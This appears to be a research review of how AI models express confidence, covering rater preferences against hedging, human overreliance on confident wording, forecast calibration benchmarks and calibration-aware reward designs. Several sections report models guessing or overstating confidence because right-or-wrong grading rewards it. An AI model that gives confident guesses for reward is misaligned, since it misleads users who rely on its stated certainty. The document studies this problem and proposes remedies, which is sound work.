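The penalty in HH-RLHF is considerably larger than in Zhou and colleagues' counts, but the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. "I think it's Nouakchott" expresses uncertainty and still answers the question, whereas a deflection does not answer it. In the PRISM dataset, which contains many conversations about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, raters disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give any opinion. Reddit users preferred definitive answers. It is therefore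 too simple to say that people prefer confidence, even as a description of these datasets, and a developer who mixes them will train on conflicting signals.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might decide which response raters chose. Their results therefore apply more to advice and opinions than to the factual questions on which researchers usually measure stated confidence. The results are also correlational, so raters may be responding to something that tends to accompany a feature rather than to the feature itself, though a reward model can learn to reward the feature in either case.

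Zhou and colleagues counted expressions in HH-RLHF and three other datasets, and scored text with an existing reward model. They have been cited as finding that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence, but their experiment didn't show this because they trained no model on that dataset.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three AI judges favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. "Embracing uncertainty" here may mean an attitude to life as much as doubt about a fact. Still, a bias against uncertainty in AI-labeled preference data may not have come from human preferences.

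### A parallel in research on flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses 23 features of the answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to predict which answer the rater chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model. All else being equal, raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs.

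In November 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examined this result with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, published the same month, also measured sycophancy in the examples that models imitate before preference training. The preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than those examples, and only OLMo 3's scored higher among the models compared.

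The evidence on hedging needs the same two checks. A preference for answers without hedges is harmful when the plain answer is wrong, but not when it is right and a hedge is unnecessary. Neither the counts by Zhou and colleagues nor the features found by Movva and colleagues separate these cases. A model could also learn to avoid hedges before any rater compares its answers, if the example answers it is trained to imitate contain few of them.

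A rater's choice may not express a settled preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of behavioral research in which people formed preferences on the spot from whatever was salient. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. In two datasets of human feedback, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers didn't test confidence or hedging, and they expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But a rater who can't tell which of two answers is true has little to judge by except qualities such as tone. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring such traits, which are hard to specify in advance.

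### How readers act on expressions of certainty

Preferring an answer is different from deciding to rely on it. Zhou and colleagues studied reliance with a game in which players asked a fictional AI agent called Marvin for the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people in the United States saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged.

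Readers, then, took an answer without any comment on its certainty as confident. So the raters who favored plain answers over hedged ones in the preference counts were choosing the answers that a reader would take as more certain, even though those answers contained no statement of certainty.

In three more versions, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on him would end with zero points, while one who followed perfectly accurate hedges would end with 25.

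When Marvin's wording was accurate throughout, the players made the right decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, when his wording was accurate. In the underconfident version, he hedged five right answers in the early rounds. The players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered completely in the later rounds, to 98%. Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and others (2023) found a similar asymmetry with numerical confidence.

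The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the weakest fifth of the players. The results still show that people can use hedges very well when they are penalized for errors and learn the right answer afterwards. Someone comparing two answers for a preference dataset usually faces no penalty and gets no such feedback, so a hedge that would have saved a user from a mistake may look like a weakness in style.

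Language matters too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual speakers make the same kind of decision in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants per language pair. They also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on translated MMLU questions when it used a strong expression of certainty.

| Language | Reliance on strong expressions | GPT-4o's error rate with them | Product |
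|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues use the product to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident error. The estimate is rough because the two factors come from different tasks, one with geography trivia and one with exam questions. The comparison between languages is more informative, since the same people answered in both.

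GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, and 59% of its expressions of certainty or uncertainty were weak ones. But participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They seem to have read the Japanese hedges partly as politeness rather than doubt. Training a model to hedge more would help readers only if they still took hedges as signs of doubt.

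### Exact numbers

None of these studies asked raters to choose between "87%" and "likely", or between "87.35%" and "87%", so they provide no direct evidence that people reward exact numbers.

A percentage is hard to classify as either a hedge or an expression of certainty. Zhou and colleagues list "I'm 100% certain" as an expression of certainty, but the number there just adds emphasis. "It's Nouakchott, 87%" implies a 13% chance of error, so a rater might see it as a hedge next to the plain "It's Nouakchott". If the rater saw it as a claim of certainty instead, it would probably still lose slightly to the plain version. Either way, the preference data suggest that raters prefer answers without a number. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that chat models, when not asked about their confidence, often expressed no uncertainty even when their answers varied a great deal between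 attempts.

When a user asks for a percentage, the answer has to include one, so the choice is between a higher number and a lower one. Leng and colleagues tested that choice with reward models, but the human studies didn't include it.

Raters might reward exactness because a precise figure can suggest that its author has measured or calculated something, and a rater who can't check the answer may take this as a sign of competence. But a rater could find "87.35%" absurd for a question about a capital city. In a comparison cited by Rathi and colleagues, people's trust rose with medium levels of stated uncertainty, so the most confident statement is not always the most trusted.

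Dai and Wang found multiples of five in chat models' answers. This is only weak evidence against a strong reward for exactness, because raters seldom see confidence scores.

A test would need to vary exactness while keeping confidence the same. "Almost certainly" and "60%" differ in both, so a preference for one wouldn't show which difference mattered. Tao and colleagues collected ratings of hedged sentences that could help match confidence levels. A researcher could pick a phrase that people read as about 87% on average and compare it with "87%" and "87.35%" in otherwise identical answers. Half the answers would need to be wrong to test whether exact numbers also make raters overlook errors, which would make a preference for them more harmful.

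### Asking raters to reward doubt

Developers can give raters instructions that counter an unguided preference for plain answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), annotators compared two versions of an assistant by how well their wording conveyed the assistant's own certainty or uncertainty. They were told to consider whether the expressions were varied, natural and suited to the context, and whether they helped the user decide how far to rely on the answer. The instructions warned against repetitive hedging in particular.

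People can recognize well-placed doubt. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its confidence before it answers, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a simple request to express uncertainty. Both kinds of prompt asked the model to express uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the judges would prefer a hedged answer to a plain one.

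Zhou and colleagues suggest three other remedies: training raters to notice a bias against uncertainty, adding more hedged answers to preference datasets, or swapping the labels of some comparisons. Movva and colleagues tried swapping labels to correct a different bias. Users of LMArena, a public site where people vote between answers, tended to vote against refusals, even when the request was harmful. After the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, a reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

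Choosing which votes to reverse would be harder for hedges. If the hedged answer always won, the model would learn to hedge everything, and readers would learn nothing from its hedges. The reward has to depend on whether the doubt was justified, which raters often can't judge from a single answer. The annotators in the 2026 study saw three answers from each version of the assistant, so they could notice when confidently worded answers contradicted one another.

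But consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model named the same wrong city every time and sounded certain, its wording would be faithful to its own state, and raters following such a guideline should reward it. Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness and factual calibration were only loosely related across their tests, and that two methods designed to improve factual calibration made the wording much less faithful.

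## Probabilities for real-world outcomes, and which way post-training moves them

People also ask language models how likely a real-world outcome is, such as a startup succeeding, not just how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. In these forecasts, a higher number doesn't always mean more confidence, because 3% is as confident a forecast as 97%. The number also depends on which outcome the user asks about, so the same doubts about a startup could produce 40% for success or 60% for failure.

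### The same scenario, asked both ways

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used this choice to look for bias in questions that have no known answer. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, everyday life, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but feels unsure of some topics. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student doesn't. The two numbers should add up to 100. Their score, called Skew, is

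Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

averaged over the scenarios. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from Zhipu. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. In a comparison of 17 models on questions in six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages.

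As a control, 15 more scenarios stated the base rate, for example that a graduate program admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the score was zero. The models could therefore use the scale and handle the negative wording, although copying a number is much easier than estimating one.

### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

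so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives a startup a 90% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure scores +40. A model that gives it a 50% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure also scores +40, though few people would call that optimism. The paper's own opening example has the reverse problem. A model rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%, which gives a score of −15. That counts as pessimism, even though the model rates success more than four times as likely as failure.

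A simple model of the errors shows why this happens. Let t be the true chance of success in percent, and suppose that a language model states

P(success) = 50 + k(t − 50) + b + c

P(failure) = 50 − k(t − 50) + b − c.

k is how strongly the forecasts move away from 50, b is the amount added to whichever outcome the question names, and c is the amount optimism adds to forecasts of good outcomes and subtracts from forecasts of bad ones. When the two lines are added, k and c cancel, and Skew equals 2b. The score therefore measures a tendency to give high numbers to whichever outcome the question names. It doesn't measure optimism that raises the forecast for success as much as it lowers the forecast for failure.

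Detecting optimism requires looking at the two averages separately. Cho and Koshiyama report them for six models as distances from 50, and the table shows them converted back into probabilities.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
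| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

The paper defines "classical optimism" as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and none of the six models meets that definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the paper's definition of pessimism, yet both are among the 14 models it calls optimistic. They even lean slightly further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differs from them mainly in giving lower numbers to both outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama recognize the problem for one model, GPT-5.4 mini, whose score they attribute to inflation of both numbers instead of optimism.

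The last column is also an imperfect measure of optimism, because nobody knows how often the students in these scenarios would pass, and failure may be the more likely outcome. The column is more useful for comparing models, since all of them saw the same scenarios.

The researchers also applied the formula to ratings of how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were. All seven models in that pilot scored between +16 and +42, which the researchers interpret as optimism. But an opportunity and a risk can both be significant, so the two ratings don't have to add up to 100.

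### Eleven base and chat pairs

To see what post-training does to the score, Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
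| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The paper describes this as post-training setting the direction of a model's optimism, but it doesn't give the separate averages for these pairs. The scores show only that the Llama chat models gave higher numbers to the outcomes in the questions than their base versions did, and the Qwen chat models gave lower ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probabilities of success and failure added up to about 66 before post-training and 107 afterwards.

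Post-training also didn't consistently make the two answers more compatible. The average total moved closer to 100 in five pairs and further from it in six. An average near 100 doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are compatible, because a total of 120 in one scenario can offset a total of 80 in another.

Some base models often failed to answer in the required format. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave readable answers only 58% to 63% of the time, and the base version of Mistral Small only 11% of the time. The researchers report that the Llama failures were unrelated to whether the question named a good or a bad outcome, but the readable answers may still be unrepresentative. The Mistral result is weak evidence because so few answers were readable. The evidence for the Llama pattern is stronger, because the two smallest base models gave readable answers at least 91% of the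 time and their scores rose the most.

Both models in each pair have the same architecture and text-prediction training, so the changes come from post-training as a whole. Cho and Koshiyama make no causal claim about which type of post-training is responsible, but they suggest that Qwen's rewards gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness, and propose testing this with the reward models. According to the paper, both families went through DPO. If preference training always pushed stated probabilities up, the Qwen scores should have risen too, unless another stage outweighed the effect. The models within a family also share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs are not independent tests.

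### Probabilities that don't add up

Earlier research found the same kind of inconsistency but did not record its direction. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

Better models and access to news haven't removed the problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it for the probabilities of real events and their opposites, which should add up to 1. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and datasets such as economic statistics. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The average squared difference between the model's totals and 1 was 0.047, which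 corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 22 percentage points (about 28 on market questions and 13 on dataset questions). Squaring removes the sign, so these figures don't show whether the totals were usually too high or too low.

The same discrepancy can be more or less serious depending on the probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) takes account of this with the measure

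v = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + β),

where p and q are the probabilities of the event and its opposite and β is a small constant. If a model states 50% and 60%, v is about 0.14. If it states 2% and 88%, v is about 0.28, although both totals are off by ten points. Near the ends of the scale, ten points can separate a rare event from a nearly impossible one.

Incoherence can also serve as a warning that a forecast is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against the law of total probability, by which

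P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B).

Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent violations of coherence clustered on particular questions and tended to accompany errors, but were unrelated to how long a model had reasoned.

Asking about both outcomes in the same prompt helps. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), when Google's Gemma model reasoned about a dice result and its opposite and then gave both probabilities together, the discrepancy nearly disappeared and the estimates became more accurate. Dice probabilities can be calculated, so this is an easier test than estimating a startup's chances. But the approach resembles asking for several guesses in one reply, which lowered stated confidence in the 2023 experiments with chat models.

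Making forecasts consistent afterwards doesn't necessarily make them accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything is perfectly coherent. If a model gives 90% for success and 50% for failure, the simplest correction averages 90% with the 50% chance of success implied by the second answer, giving 70%. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, corrections of this type improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts fully consistent, but worsened the score by 4%. The researchers' own method, a trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3%.

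### Do forecasts hedge toward 50%?

In the simple model above, k below 1 means the language model is hedging, with forecasts too close to 50%, and k above 1 means it is overconfident, with forecasts that are too extreme. Estimating k requires known outcomes, and researchers use events that happened after the language model's training data ended.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested 14 chat models on questions from five forecasting platforms. Most did no better than always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' users. The researchers then built a system that searched for news and averaged six forecasts, three of them from a GPT-4 model they had trained on its more successful predictions. It scored 0.179.

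The system was well calibrated overall, but it rarely gave low probabilities. Events it considered very unlikely happened even less often than it forecast, and events it considered very likely happened more often. The errors at both ends indicate hedging, because a general tendency towards high numbers would explain only the errors at the lower end. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the system hedged because of its safety training and give one example, but they didn't compare it with a model without such training.

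Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, make a similar claim. They write that language models hedge toward 50%, "likely stemming from" RLHF. Their system, based on OpenAI's o3, combined ten forecasts and then multiplied the log odds by √3:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p)).

This adjustment turns 60% into about 67% and 85% into about 95%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, applying it to the average of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

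The improvement shows that the averages were too close to 50%, but averaging can cause this even when each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each sees a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. If the pieces are independent, together they justify about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

Alur and colleagues' comparison with human forecasters supports this explanation. They applied the correction to the median of about eight forecasts per question from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The best multiplier for the superforecasters was 1.72, close to √3, so forecasts can need this correction even without RLHF. The best multiplier for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so some of the hedging may be specific to the models.

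One of the paper's two examples of hedging is more convincing than the other. In the weaker example, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise within a month. The historical rate was about 61%, so 60% was a reasonable forecast, and the index's later rise doesn't show that it was cautious. The other example concerned whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The model wrote that it was lowering its estimate from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknown risks. This is plainly hedging, but it added only 0.0005 to the Brier penalty.

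A year later, Yuan and colleagues tried Platt scaling, the same type of correction, on GPT-5.1's forecasts without averaging them first. It made the Brier score 1.7% worse. If these forecasts had been too close to 50%, moving them away from 50% should have helped. The model and questions were also newer, so the lack of averaging may not fully explain the different result. Even so, models trained with preference data don't always hedge toward 50%.

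### Overconfident forecasts

Several benchmarks find overconfidence instead. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models without access to news on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Nel reports that all five were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

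GPT-5.2's figure probably results from a misunderstanding of the scale. The prompt's instructions were to predict "yes" or "no" and then give a confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". GPT-5.2 predicted "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 confidence numbers was below 50. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it predicted, so a 95 after a "no" meant the event was very unlikely. The ECE calculation treated that 95 as a 95% probability of "yes".

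The published results for GPT-5.2's 104 highest numbers fit this explanation. Nel reports an accuracy of 33.7% for this group, but another table gives an error rate of 27.7% for predictions with confidence above 90%, so about 72% were right. The 33.7% appears to be the share of events that happened. If the numbers refer to the model's own predictions, the relevant accuracy is about 72%.

Overall, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%, so it was still overconfident by about 15 points. That gap is not unusual; Qwen3-235B's was 16 points. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration depends heavily on GPT-5.2's inflated ECE.

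Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the scale as instructed, so its results are easier to interpret. When it gave events less than a 10% chance, its forecasts averaged 5%, but 19% of the events happened. When it gave them a 90% chance or more, its forecasts averaged 95%, but 70% happened. These groups contain only 36 and 20 forecasts, but in both the forecasts were too extreme, whereas hedging would have pulled them toward 50%.

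The prompt can affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models that gave a direct forecast were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen-32B was close to certain about events that happened half the time. When the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

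Calibration also depends on the subject of the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology.

Some models' low calibration errors may reflect other people's forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, report small errors for many models on 1,367 events, but they included current market prices in the prompt, so a model could do well by staying close to the price. Alur and colleagues found that adding market prices improved the Brier score of a model without search from 0.116 to 0.103, while the prices alone scored 0.096.

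"Underconfident" can also mean giving probabilities that are too low in general, which corresponds to a negative b. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the word this way for frontier models whose probabilities for scientific claims were lower than the share of claims that held up. A hedging model would instead give numbers that are too low for likely claims and too high for unlikely ones.

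Alur and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes forecasts too cautious, while Nel suggests that it makes them overconfident by rewarding confident answers. Neither paper compares a model before and after RLHF. Post-training can improve forecasts if the training data include outcomes. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), this kind of training reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.142 to 0.029, lower than GPT-5's 0.081.

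### Bold about its answers, cautious about events

A model can be overconfident about its answers and underconfident about future events, because calibration depends on the set of questions. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 trivia answers and gets 70 right. Its stated confidence is 25 points too high. If it then gives a 60% chance to each of 100 future events and 75 happen, its probabilities are 15 points too low.

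The two requests also differ because confidence in an answer concerns something the model has already chosen. Earlier experiments found that models state higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own. In a forecast, the user names the event, so the model can state any probability without contradicting itself. Nel's prompt combined the two requests by asking for a prediction first, which may explain why GPT-5.2 treated a question about an event as a question about its own answer.

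*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in the same football matches, and for a separate rating of their overall confidence in each forecast. The averaged outcome probabilities broadly matched how often the results occurred, with no consistent bias up or down. The confidence ratings were not calibrated probabilities of being right, but forecasts with higher ratings tended to be better. The result the model considered most likely occurred in 49.8% of cases in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest.

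The source of the uncertainty may also matter. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes a lack of knowledge, which better information could remove, from randomness in the event itself. Next month's bond prices are obviously uncertain, and a model asked about them can respond with base rates and lists of risks, as o3 did. But if a model misremembers who won a prize in 2018, nothing in the question reveals the mistake. This would explain why the same model is more cautious about forecasts, though none of these benchmarks tests this directly.

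Both tendencies can also appear within one forecasting benchmark. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether and when scientific advances would happen. The models were close to chance on the yes-or-no questions and substantially overconfident, yet all six predicted dates that were, on average, 5 to 36 months too late.

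Post-training may even raise the percentages a model gives to answers to factual questions while lowering its probabilities for real-world outcomes. OptimismBench and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models both tested Qwen3 4B. On the factual questions in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, post-training almost certainly raised the percentages the model gave to answer options, most of which were wrong. In OptimismBench, the sum of its probabilities for success and failure fell on average from about 100 to 85.

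However, models aren't always cautious when asked about the future. The model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* greatly overestimated its chances of solving mathematical conjectures, though it was forecasting its own success.

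## Rewarding correct answers, and rewarding accurate percentages

When a model trains on questions with known answers, a program rewards it for answering correctly. Nobody compares answers at this stage, so any overconfidence that this training produces can't come from raters who like a confident tone. Developers can also make the reward depend on the percentage the model states, which can train the model to state more accurate percentages.

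### Why guessing pays

In an exam that takes no points off for wrong answers, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to language models. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better on average if there is any chance of being right. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing.

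In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for the birthday of their co-author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when Kalai was born.

The same incentive exists outside training, because developers compare their models on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges to rate replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with a mistake in it.

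This argument concerns whether a model answers at all. It doesn't show that right-or-wrong grading favors high percentages, because the grade doesn't depend on the percentage a model states. If training on these grades raises stated confidence, it must do so indirectly.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model, which has not yet been trained with rewards, will produce errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. "Calibrated" here describes the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, so the theorem doesn't apply to the percentages it writes.

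### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the grading rule to the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

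With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, and at zero the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

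The researchers call a model behaviorally calibrated if it declines to answer when it should under every threshold. The model never has to write a percentage, but a user could work out its confidence by raising the threshold until it stops answering.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, tests the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered normally and also with a simple check, in which the model produced two answers and declined to answer if it judged that they disagreed. In the table, "net score" means right answers minus wrong answers, as a share of all questions. The last column shows the net score without the check when the prompt stated the scoring rule.

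| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The check raised every model's net score but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule without the check also helped, most of all for Grok 4, so these models can adjust how often they answer when told the penalty for an error.

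The models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalty. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. The researchers measured this overconfidence from the models' behavior, without asking for a percentage.

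Ranking models by accuracy can hide large differences in how often they are wrong. On the plain questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined the rest. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come entirely from guessing more.

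Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in their prompts. A model that behaves well when the prompt states a penalty may not behave well without one.

### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues make the model state a percentage and include it in the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model still gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the Brier score of its stated confidence q is then subtracted:

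reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q².

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, both would earn 0.6 on average.

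Under this formula, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When it states an honest percentage, its average reward is p², which increases with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

This reward is closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, from July 2026, proves the general connection. Imagine entering one answer in a long series of exams, each with a different threshold t. Stating 60% commits the model to answering in every exam with a threshold below 60% and leaving the others blank. If each exam's points count with weight 2(1 − t), the totals are

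right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t / (1 − t) dt = −q²,

which are exactly the rewards in RLCR. A model that overstates its confidence enters exams in which it should expect to lose points. One that understates it skips exams in which it should expect to gain them.

### One base model, two rewards

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. One copy learned from right-or-wrong rewards and the other from RLCR, and neither run used a drift penalty. The researchers tested both copies on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar tasks covering trivia, common sense,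 science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated probabilities were already very inaccurate before any reward or rater had influenced it. It answered 40% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to about 93%, so its average stated confidence was probably above 90%.

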